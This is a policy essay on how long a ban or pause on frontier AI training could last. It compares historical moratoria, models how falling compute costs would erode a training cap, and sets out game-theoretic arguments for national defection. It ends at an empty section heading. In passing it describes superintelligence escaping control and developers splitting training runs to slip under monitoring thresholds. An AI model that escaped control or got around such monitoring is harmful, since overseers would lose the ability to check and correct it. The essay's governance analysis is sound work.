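A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and the end of 2025, most recently in 2017. This restraint looks less secure in 2026 than it did a few years ago. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His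 energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### German nuclear power

On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel put a three-month hold on a plan to keep Germany's reactors running longer. Her government also shut the oldest reactors for safety checks. By the end of June parliament had voted to close eight of the seventeen reactors for good and the rest by the end of 2022. Germany kept the last three running until 15 April 2023 because it was short of gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

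Germany's 2011 nuclear halt is Barnett's best example of a brief halt that became permanent, but most of the phase-out had been planned before it. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. Merkel's coalition postponed those closures only in late 2010, a few months before Fukushima. The 2011 phase-out decision therefore returned the country to roughly its earlier schedule. It had the support of an anti-nuclear movement that had been active since the 1970s and had its own party in parliament.

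AI has no equivalent of that movement yet. The American midterms showed that many voters are worried about data centres, but no governing party in a large country has passed a law to end frontier development. Advocates of a three-month halt to AI would therefore start with much less political support when trying to win a majority for a longer one.

### Human cloning and the 14-day limit

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within days, President Bill Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. His bioethics commission recommended a law against reproductive cloning, which creates a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else, but wanted the law to expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to reconsider it. Congress never passed such a law. Other governments,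 including Britain's in 2001, passed bans with no end date, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning.

Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. The bans may be only part of the reason. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often die around birth, so a doctor who tried to clone a person would probably cause a series of miscarriages. Few people want a genetic copy enough to accept this when they can have children by in vitro fertilisation. Nobody appears to have cloned a person in the United States either, although it has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. Its drug regulator does claim authority over such experiments, so the US case is only partial evidence of how much the laws matter.

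The 14-day limit on embryo research also lasted for decades, helped by a technical barrier. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around day 14, the first line of the future body appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, with no end date, and other countries adopted it through laws or research guidelines.

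For about 25 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab had little effect on research, because scientists could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer experiments off its list of forbidden work. It proposed that reviewers judge them case by case where national law allows and the public supports it. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised its government to raise the limit to 28 days. So far the loosening consists mostly of advice and guidelines, and the society's decision did not change British law.

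A ban on superintelligence would be in a similar position today. No company can build such a system yet, so companies would give up nothing by promising not to. Years of compliance would be poor evidence that the ban was strong if nobody could have broken it in that time.

### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the ban was meant to prevent sonic booms, the loud noise people on the ground hear from the shock waves of an aircraft flying faster than sound. Researchers could not say how strong a boom people should have to tolerate, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited, so the FAA banned the speed itself. It noted at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without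 a boom reaching the ground, and it included a procedure for test flights to demonstrate this.

The ban had no end date, and for decades the FAA made little progress towards replacing it. In 1986 it asked for information on new noise standards for supersonic aircraft. It proposed some for takeoff and landing in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research. In 2018 Congress told it to take up the subject again. In the meantime engineers had learned to use an effect called Mach cutoff, in which the right combination of altitude, speed and weather bends the sonic boom back upward. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated it with a test aircraft in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

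In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The proposal would let aircraft break the sound barrier over land as long as the boom raised the pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Public comments closed on 17 August, and the rule was still pending on 25 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Free Times reports that the FAA hopes to finish it, together with new standards for takeoff and landing, by the middle of 2027. A bill to force the change passed the House in March 2026 and went to the Senate, where it also has sponsors from both parties.

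This ban was still in force after 53 years, even though a president and many members of both parties wanted to end it and engineers had largely removed the reason for it. The case supports the view that a halt without an expiry date is hard to lift. It also shows a fairly simple way to lift one. The FAA plans to replace the speed limit, which was only a proxy for noise, with a limit on noise itself. A cap on training compute is likewise a proxy for a model's danger. If researchers learn to measure that danger directly, a government could replace the cap with a limit on dangerous abilities.

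### Whether bans are either short or permanent

Only three of the seven cases fit Barnett's division well. Scientists and officials ended the recombinant DNA moratorium quickly, while Germany's ban on nuclear power and the bans on human cloning have lasted. American officials lifted the gain-of-function pause but imposed a stricter one seven years later. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed, and governments later agreed to a narrower ban. The 14-day limit and the supersonic ban held for decades before they began to weaken.

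Four of the cases began as temporary measures: the recombinant DNA moratorium, the 2014 funding pause, the test moratorium and the German moratorium. Only the German moratorium led directly to a lasting ban. The test moratorium lasted almost two years beyond the single year that Eisenhower first offered, then failed. Four cases are too few to give a precise probability, but they give little support to Barnett's expectation that a temporary moratorium on AI would be extended by default. None of them can test his main reason, that it is difficult to prove a model safe.

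Long bans have also delayed technologies less than their length suggests, which matters because Barnett counts the delay to the technology. In five of the seven cases, a ban has lasted more than ten years, if the 1963 treaty counts. But the treaty let governments keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and the 14-day limit did not constrain researchers until 2016. Even the supersonic ban may have caused little delay at first. Airlines could still fly Concorde at supersonic speeds over the oceans, but it burned so much fuel that only 14 entered commercial service.

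### How AI compares with the seven cases

Four features help explain why some of these bans held better than others. A ban is easier to keep when breaking it brings little gain, others would notice a violation, people can get most of what they want another way, and the banned activity remains difficult and expensive.

| Case | Economic or military gain from breaking the ban | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Did the activity become cheaper or easier? |
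|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small in 1974, large once companies could make drugs with it | Hard, since an ordinary laboratory was enough | Few | Yes, quickly |
| Gain-of-function research | Mostly scientific | Easy in grant applications, hard in private work | Some safer experiments | Yes |
| Nuclear tests in the open air | Large military gain | Easy | Underground tests, later computer simulation | Not much |
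| German nuclear power | Moderate | Very easy | Coal, gas, wind, solar and imports | No, new plants became more expensive |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Hard in secret, easier if someone announces a birth | In vitro fertilisation, adoption | Somewhat, but it remains unreliable |
| Embryo research after 14 days | Small, mostly scientific | Hard, unless scientists publish | Animal embryos, embryo models made from stem cells | Yes, possible in practice since about 2016 |
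| Supersonic flight over land | Moderate for airlines | Very easy, since people hear the boom | Slower jets, routes over the sea | Yes, in that quiet flight became possible |
| Frontier AI | Very large, both economic and military | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | Existing and specialised models, but nothing equal to advanced AI | Yes, quickly |

The biggest obstacle to a lasting pause on AI is how much there is to gain from building it. Of the seven cases, only nuclear testing offered a comparable military advantage, and the halt on all tests broke down in under three years. The treaty that lasted allowed countries to keep testing underground.

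Detection is more favourable to a pause, at least for now, because satellites can photograph large data centres. But an inspector outside cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, so an agreement would need a way to check which.

Whether AI has good substitutes depends on what people want from it. Someone who wants help with programming can keep using today's models, and a biologist may need only a specialised model for proteins. But governments and companies that want machines to do nearly all human intellectual work have no substitute for advanced AI. If a pause left smaller training runs legal, developers could use them to continue much of their work, as nuclear powers did with underground tests. This would make the pause easier to accept but less effective.

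The last column also counts against a lasting pause on AI, because better methods and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training. Falling costs affected the seven bans differently, though. Advances in embryo research put pressure on the 14-day limit by making it possible to exceed. In supersonic flight, progress made it possible to avoid the harm that the ban was meant to prevent. AI research could have either effect, depending on whether researchers learn to control models faster than they learn to build them cheaply.

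The recombinant DNA moratorium ended because within a year scientists had a practical way to handle the danger, a reason that the four features leave out. Later experience suggested that they had overestimated the danger. A pause on AI could also end early, without anyone breaking it, if it produced good evidence that advanced models were controllable.

### The wider record of technological restraint

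Several researchers think that lists of famous bans make restraint look rarer than it is. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that people remember the weapons countries built and the treaties that failed, but forget the machines nobody made. Edward Teller, for instance, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got beyond the design stage. Between 31 and 38 countries had or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave it up. In a separate comment, Maas said he had collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, though he noted that many needed much more study.

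Some of Maas's examples had little to do with fear of the technology. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union dropped an early plan for a national computer network, and French officials' conflicts of interest ended the hovertrain project. These examples suggest that states and companies do not pursue every technology that would benefit them. They are weaker evidence that governments can stop a technology because it is dangerous.

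Maas attributes the decline of the American electric car in the early twentieth century to taste, saying buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader replied that batteries were simply much worse than petrol engines until recently. If that explains the decline, the case should be removed from the list. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, but he warns against assuming that any abandoned technology must have been useless. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

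AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for the most relevant cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. These are cases where people gave up a technology they could expect to gain a lot from because it would harm others. By that standard, human cloning is a weak case, since hardly anyone stood to gain much. The German nuclear phase-out is a stronger one, although many of the people who wanted it lived near the reactors and feared for themselves.

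Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists similar examples, including the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year. This shows that regulators can hold back something very valuable for decades. But most of the people who died lived in poor countries, so a vaccine maker could not have earned close to what the vaccine was worth. An AI company expects to sell its models to nearly everyone, so it has a much stronger reason to fight or evade a ban.

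Maas doubts that AI is a promising candidate for restraint. In his survey, countries and companies stopped more readily when development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies can sell each new model while they develop the next, and several of them compete. Public dislike of AI, however, has grown a good deal since he wrote in 2022. He concludes that past cases offer no reliable plan for restraining AI, but that lawyers should look beyond treaties, for example at ways of steering investment in hardware.

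The economist Matt Clancy gives arguments for and against the view that banning one method would achieve much. One argument is that the number of possible technologies is enormous, and one that gets an early lead, often by luck, tends to keep it. If that holds for AI, blocking the present approach could delay advanced AI for a long time. The other is that the useful discoveries may be few, with many routes to each, in which case researchers banned from training huge models would find another way to similar results.

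### Objections to the comparison

Five of the seven bans have lasted more than ten years, but seven cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of all technology bans, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share that last that long would run from 29% to 96%, which is compatible with almost any view of how long an AI pause could last. The cases also aren't independent, since the United States played a part in most of them and several concern biology.

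These bans are not a random sample. People who write about bans pick the famous ones, and a ban often becomes famous because it lasted or because it failed dramatically. A minor halt that a ministry dropped after four months would be hard to find in any history book. Counting Maas's forgotten technologies would make the record look more favourable to restraint, but counting forgotten bans might make it look less favourable, and nobody knows which group is larger.

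All seven cases are also bans that were imposed, and campaigners have presumably asked for many more that never were. The cases can help estimate how long an AI pause would last once it began, but not how likely governments are to begin one, and much of Barnett's forecast depends on that likelihood.

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that no earlier technology offered such large benefits. If breaking a ban on AI would make a country as rich as Barnett thinks possible, then evidence from embryo research or airliners is nearly irrelevant, and even nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide. A nuclear test made a country safer or more feared, but it didn't do the work of millions of scientists and engineers, as AI might.

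People who favour a pause can answer that the gain depends on surviving. In most of the seven cases the harm would have fallen largely on others, such as the people under a flight path, and AI Impacts looks for harms of exactly this kind. Superintelligence that escaped control would also kill the people who built it. Suppose a government believes that breaking the ban would bring a gain G if all goes well and a loss L with probability p, and that its rivals are keeping to the ban. Then breaking it pays only if:

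(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the government thinks the loss would be ten times as bad as the gain would be good, it should keep the ban whenever p, the probability of the loss, is above one in eleven (about 9%). The threshold is higher if the gain is much larger, or if the government suspects a rival will build the system anyway, because it may then face the loss whether or not it complies.

The answer therefore works only for leaders who believe in the danger and trust their rivals to hold back. Yudkowsky would put the probability of that danger close to one, while Trump would presumably put it near zero. American and Soviet leaders had far less to disagree about in 1963 because both governments could measure the fallout from nuclear tests.

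## How falling training costs would weaken a ban

A ban on large training runs can weaken even if nobody breaks it. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a much smaller run may eventually produce the model the ban was meant to prevent. A developer could then build it legally, or secretly on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. Matthew Barnett wrote that training advanced AI will at some point become very cheap, so he thought a long pause would need very intrusive surveillance.

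### How long a fixed ban would hold

Suppose a forbidden model would cost C dollars to train today. The price of computing halves every h years, and better methods divide the compute that the model needs by a every year. After t years the model costs C × 2^(−t/h) × a^(−t). Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives:

years until the model costs B = ln(C/B) / (ln 2/h + ln a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far the cost has to fall, and the bottom measures how fast it falls each year.

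The cost of training a $10 billion model would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 to fit a budget of $10 million, which many companies and some individuals could afford, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. If computing prices halve every 2.5 years and methods become three times as efficient every year, the denominator is 0.28 + 1.10 = 1.38, so the ban holds for about 6.9 / 1.38 = 5 years. The table gives results for other rates and for a budget of $1 billion, which even a fairly small state could afford.

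| Situation | h | a | Years until $1 billion | Years until $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 2.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Research slows, chips continue | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 13 |
| Chips slow, research continues | 10 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Research nearly stops, chips continue | 2.5 | 1.05 | 7.1 | 21 |
| Chips slow and research nearly stops | 10 | 1.05 | 19.5 | 58 |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows what it would cost to train a superintelligence. In the table, the time gained depends heavily on whether governments restrain chips and research as well as training runs. Slowing only the chips gains less than a year, because better methods account for four fifths of the yearly fall in cost when a = 3. Nearly stopping research gains 16 years, and doing both gains more than 50.

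A ban could control chips more easily than research, because chip production has bottlenecks that research lacks. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett) writes in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, a handful of suppliers provide their machines and memory, and new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

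The formula leaves out some costs. A developer with $10 million for the final training run must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so the real date would be somewhat later. But a developer who starts from a model with public weights doesn't have to pay for the whole run, which could make the date earlier.

### Checking Matthew Barnett's figures

In the first of two calculations in 2023, Matthew Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000%, to eleven times its previous level. He wrote that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so continued progress might undo the increase in about a decade.

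The arithmetic is right. Eleven is about 2^3.46, so prices have to halve about three and a half times, which takes 7 years at the faster rate and a little over 10 at the slower one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a more recent estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate prices halve every 2.6 years, and undoing an elevenfold increase takes about nine years, which is within the same range.

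The weak assumption here is that chips would keep improving at the old pace. A ban strict enough to make them eleven times as expensive would probably also shrink the sales that pay for better designs and new factories. If prices then halved only every ten years, they would take about 35 years to return to their level before the ban.

His second calculation estimated how cheap advanced AI might eventually become. He started from the median estimate of the brain's computing power by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that training human-level AI should eventually be possible with about 10^24 operations, at a cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. He did not show the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. Carlsmith's figure is about 10^15 operations per second, and thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, so a brain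 performs about 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. The price is also plausible. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. Renting it at $2 an hour would cost $1.4 million.

However, the 10^24 figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, but he did not rule out a requirement above 10^21, which would make the total over a million times larger. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. But Matthew Barnett argued that evolution did not select for low economic cost, so machines might eventually need even less computation than the brain does.

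Current methods are far less efficient than this. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and none of them could do nearly all human intellectual work. The figure is best read as a guess, with no date attached, about how little computation training could eventually need. If it is right, though, developers could eventually train human-level AI with a tenth of the 10^25 operations that Sanders and Casar's bill sets as its threshold.

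### How fast methods are improving

Researchers can track computing prices fairly well, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Matthew Barnett relied on a study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which he summarised as finding that the required compute halves every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the study's result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The central estimate is a gain of 2.5 times a year, which matches Barnett's nine months, but the interval covers halving times from about 5 to 15 months.

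For language models, the usual reference has been *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 3 times a year between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

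Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. Developers had been improving methods and increasing compute at the same time, so the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the two effects. Within each generation, Meta trained small and large models in the same way, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among the most capable models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

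The plausible range around the estimate of 6 runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Llama models, of which there were only twelve. The Llama 2 models alone imply a gain of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models a gain of about 20 times. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

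Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each of several scores on a widely used index of AI capability, he found the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date, then fitted a line to see how quickly that minimum fell. A weighted average of the lines implied that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median line implied a factor of 16. After considering other studies too, Scher estimated a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

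Several of these lines rest on only a few models. One implied a gain of nearly 30,000 times a year, and another about 2. A commenter objected that two notoriously wasteful models had driven the result, but when Scher removed them, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection and agreed that 3 was too low. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Their forecasts were fairly close, with Scher predicting a gain of 20 times over the following year and the commenter's forecast implying about 13.

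Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and others. Its author, who had worked on some of them, guesses that training efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, but says he might give a different number on another day. The next table shows the formula's results for these estimates, again for a thousandfold fall in cost and with computing prices halving every 2.5 years.

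| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Years until $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 5.0 (1.6 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 3.3 (1.6 to 25) |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.7 (1.6 to 7) |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.1 (1.2 to 7) |

If any of the central estimates continued to hold, a fixed ban would keep the $10 billion model out of reach of a $10 million budget for five years at most. But Scher's figure in particular may not apply to a capability that nobody has reached yet. He measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. They often do this by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. An effective ban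 would prevent anyone from building the forbidden model, so nobody could distil it. Catch-up rates are more relevant to dangerous abilities that some model already has when the ban begins.

### Whether progress would slow without large runs

All these estimates come from a period when developers also used more compute every year. A ban would stop that growth, and researchers disagree about how much methods would still improve.

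The best evidence for a sharp slowdown comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify the inventions behind the gains of 2012 to 2023, which the 2024 study put at a factor of 22,000. They undid improvements to a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. The total was still below 100 after they added published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data.

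They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this widening gap to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times from the switch. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplies the gain by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

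If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on compute. They estimate that for a training run of only 10^16 operations, a decade of progress may have brought about a 20-fold gain. That is 1.35 times a year, close to the rate at which the ban in the first table holds for 13 years. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. The 2024 study looked for such effects in data on published models and judged them negligible.

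An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of the idea, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute grows. If a law fixed T, progress would eventually stop altogether, however clever the researchers were. But the same appendix suggests another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Perhaps developers invented methods that suit large runs precisely because they were preparing for large runs. In that case, researchers who could only do small runs would look for methods that suit those, and progress might slow much less.

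Researchers could keep improving algorithms under a ban. In his 2025 study, Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments had used. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight modern chips and to the amount of compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion based on improvements that work at any scale, and notes that DeepSeek trained its nearly frontier-level model despite restrictions on its hardware.

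Peter Barnett counted innovations without weighing their importance, and he missed failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The transformer's inventors, for example, used a single machine with eight chips, so they could have worked under a very strict limit, but most of the gain appeared only when others trained far larger models. A ban would allow such discoveries but prevent anyone from getting the gains that require larger training runs. Experiments are also getting bigger. If the trend continued to 2028, the typical innovation that needs substantial compute would take about 10^24 operations to develop, and a limit at that level might begin to slow research.

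Researchers also use large experiments to learn which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This is a serious problem for a company planning a huge model, but much less so for a developer under a ban, who only needs methods that work in the training runs the law allows.

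The evidence for a sharp slowdown has a more basic weakness. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so their figures for 2023 come from extending a trend by about five orders of magnitude. They also left out most of what happens after pre-training and did not test the effect of data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress. It notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would be surprising if nearly all gains depended on scale. And a law that capped training runs at 10^24 or 10^25 operations would still allow runs with millions of times more compute than those experiments used.

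A rough calculation of what the dispute means for a ban can start from Epoch AI's guess of a 10-fold gain a year. If growing compute accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, the remaining 12% is 10^0.12, or about 1.3 times a year. If it accounted for half, the rest is 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times a year. With ordinary progress in chips, the $10 billion model would then cost $10 million or less in roughly 5 to 13 years. The 88% comes from pre-training before 2023 and may not apply to current methods, but a range like this seems more reasonable than the two or three years implied by the fastest estimates or the several decades that many supporters of a ban want.

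In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make algorithmic progress rapid again just by running. A ban on training would normally still allow people to run them. A shortage of compute for experiments might limit this progress, and Epoch AI leans towards thinking it would. But a government that wants slow progress would be safer starting the ban before such models exist.

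### Lowering the limit year by year

Most supporters of a ban want to lower the limit on training compute over time, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. *Taking control* (2023) called for a global moratorium on training runs above 10^24 operations, with an international body to adjust the figure as techniques improved.

To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit has to fall as fast as methods improve. If it starts at L and methods become a times as efficient every year, then:

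limit after t years = L / a^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year (a = 3), the Sanders bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10^24 after one year and 4 × 10^22 after five. Even yearly revisions may be too slow, because at Scher's rate of 20, a limit that was right in January would be twenty times too high by the end of December.

A government can delay the first cut to its limit by starting with a low one. If training a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations today, a limit of 10^24 leaves a thousandfold margin, which lasts a little over six years at a = 3. Proposed limits vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an earlier treaty proposal at 10^21. European law also sets a threshold, at 10^25, but only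 to impose extra duties on developers.

MIRI's draft treaty is at the strict end of recent proposals. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, less than the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would also monitor runs above 10^22, an amount that 16 high-end chips can perform in about a week. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10^23. Many of those models had public weights, so MIRI thought it was too late to stop people from using them but still possible to prevent large modifications.

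Each cut to the compute limit affects more people. According to the 2023 proposal, the vast majority of AI development needed far less than 10^24 operations. A limit of 10^22 would reach universities and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. The regulator would also have to guess how low to set the limit, because it could measure how quickly methods improve for the models it allows, but nobody could safely check how little compute a forbidden one now needs. It would ban harmless research if it overestimated progress, and might let someone build a dangerous model legally if it underestimated progress.

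Eventually the limit falls to a level that ordinary computers can reach. A good graphics card for video games can perform about 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations today, one such card is about 300,000 times too slow to train it in a year. That gap shrinks as the required compute falls and as cards get faster, so the same formula applies, with h as the number of years in which a card's speed doubles. Closing the gap takes about 9 years at h = 2.5 and a = 3, and about 23 years at h = 2.5 and a = 1.3. With chips and research both heavily restrained, at h = 10 and a = 1.05, it takes more than a century.

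Peter Barnett says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 treaty proposal, acknowledges a similar problem with compute thresholds as advanced models become smaller and cheaper to build. Enforcement could fail well before a single card is enough, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small clusters in different places, each of which might be too small to require monitoring. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would have to find many more of them.

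How long a falling limit can delay advanced AI therefore depends on how quickly research reduces the computing power needed to train it. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Ideally, he would aim these restrictions narrowly at work that makes AI more capable in general. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts some AI research.

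It may be hard to draw that line without stopping some of the research that a pause is meant to make time for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this problem in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people studying existing models might learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they understand it well enough to make it safe. They don't think a monitoring regime can last forever, because they expect that researchers would eventually find far cheaper methods or that someone would get around the ban. Even two of the best-known supporters of a worldwide ban therefore regard it as a way to gain time.

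## Whether a long pause would need a world government

As training gets cheaper, more countries could break a ban, and eventually individuals could too. Matthew Barnett concluded that a long pause would probably require a world government. He thought a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

### Why some country would defect

The argument starts from what a country could gain by defecting, that is, by breaking the pause to get ahead.

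1. AI that can do nearly all intellectual work acts like a huge addition to a country's workforce. A country that builds it while the others hold back could become very rich, or strong enough to dominate them.
2. Every government knows this, and no authority stands above governments to make them keep their promises.
3. A pause on AI holds only if every country able to build it complies, and falling costs keep adding to their number.
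4. Sooner or later one of them defects, unless the others watch it closely enough to notice and are strong enough to stop it.

The number of countries that could build advanced AI strongly affects whether a pause lasts. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the pause in any year. The chance that none of them breaks it in twenty years is 0.99^(10 × 20), or about 13%. With only two such countries, it is about 67%. Real governments react to one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but a pause that depends on two governments is still much safer than one that depends on ten.

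Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Governments would all collect more if they agreed on a high minimum tax on capital. But a country that sets a low rate attracts money from everywhere else, so tax havens have survived repeated attempts to get rid of them. Since a country could gain far more from advanced AI than from low taxes, he expects a pause to be even harder to maintain.

The comparison with tax havens is weaker than it looks, because large countries can tolerate losing some revenue. They would have a much stronger reason to act against a country they believed was building something lethal. A small country can also become a tax haven just by passing a law, whereas an AI project needs chips that it probably has to buy abroad.

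A forum post, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, puts the argument in terms of game theory. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a higher authority, because whoever cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. In the simplest case, cooperation holds if:

gain from cheating once ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × loss in each later round

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a player values the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a player benefits from cheating only when the gain is more than nine times the loss per round. The post argues that this reasoning fails for superintelligence because the first country to build it could win permanently. Nobody could then punish the winner, so the right-hand side of the formula would fall to zero.

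The post then applies a rule called minimax regret to a government that cannot estimate the chance that a rival is cheating. Under this rule, the government picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. If it pauses and a rival does not, it may end up permanently subordinate to that rival. If it defects and gets caught, it suffers sanctions or an attack, which it would presumably survive. On these assumptions, every government should defect.

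### From watching governments to watching people

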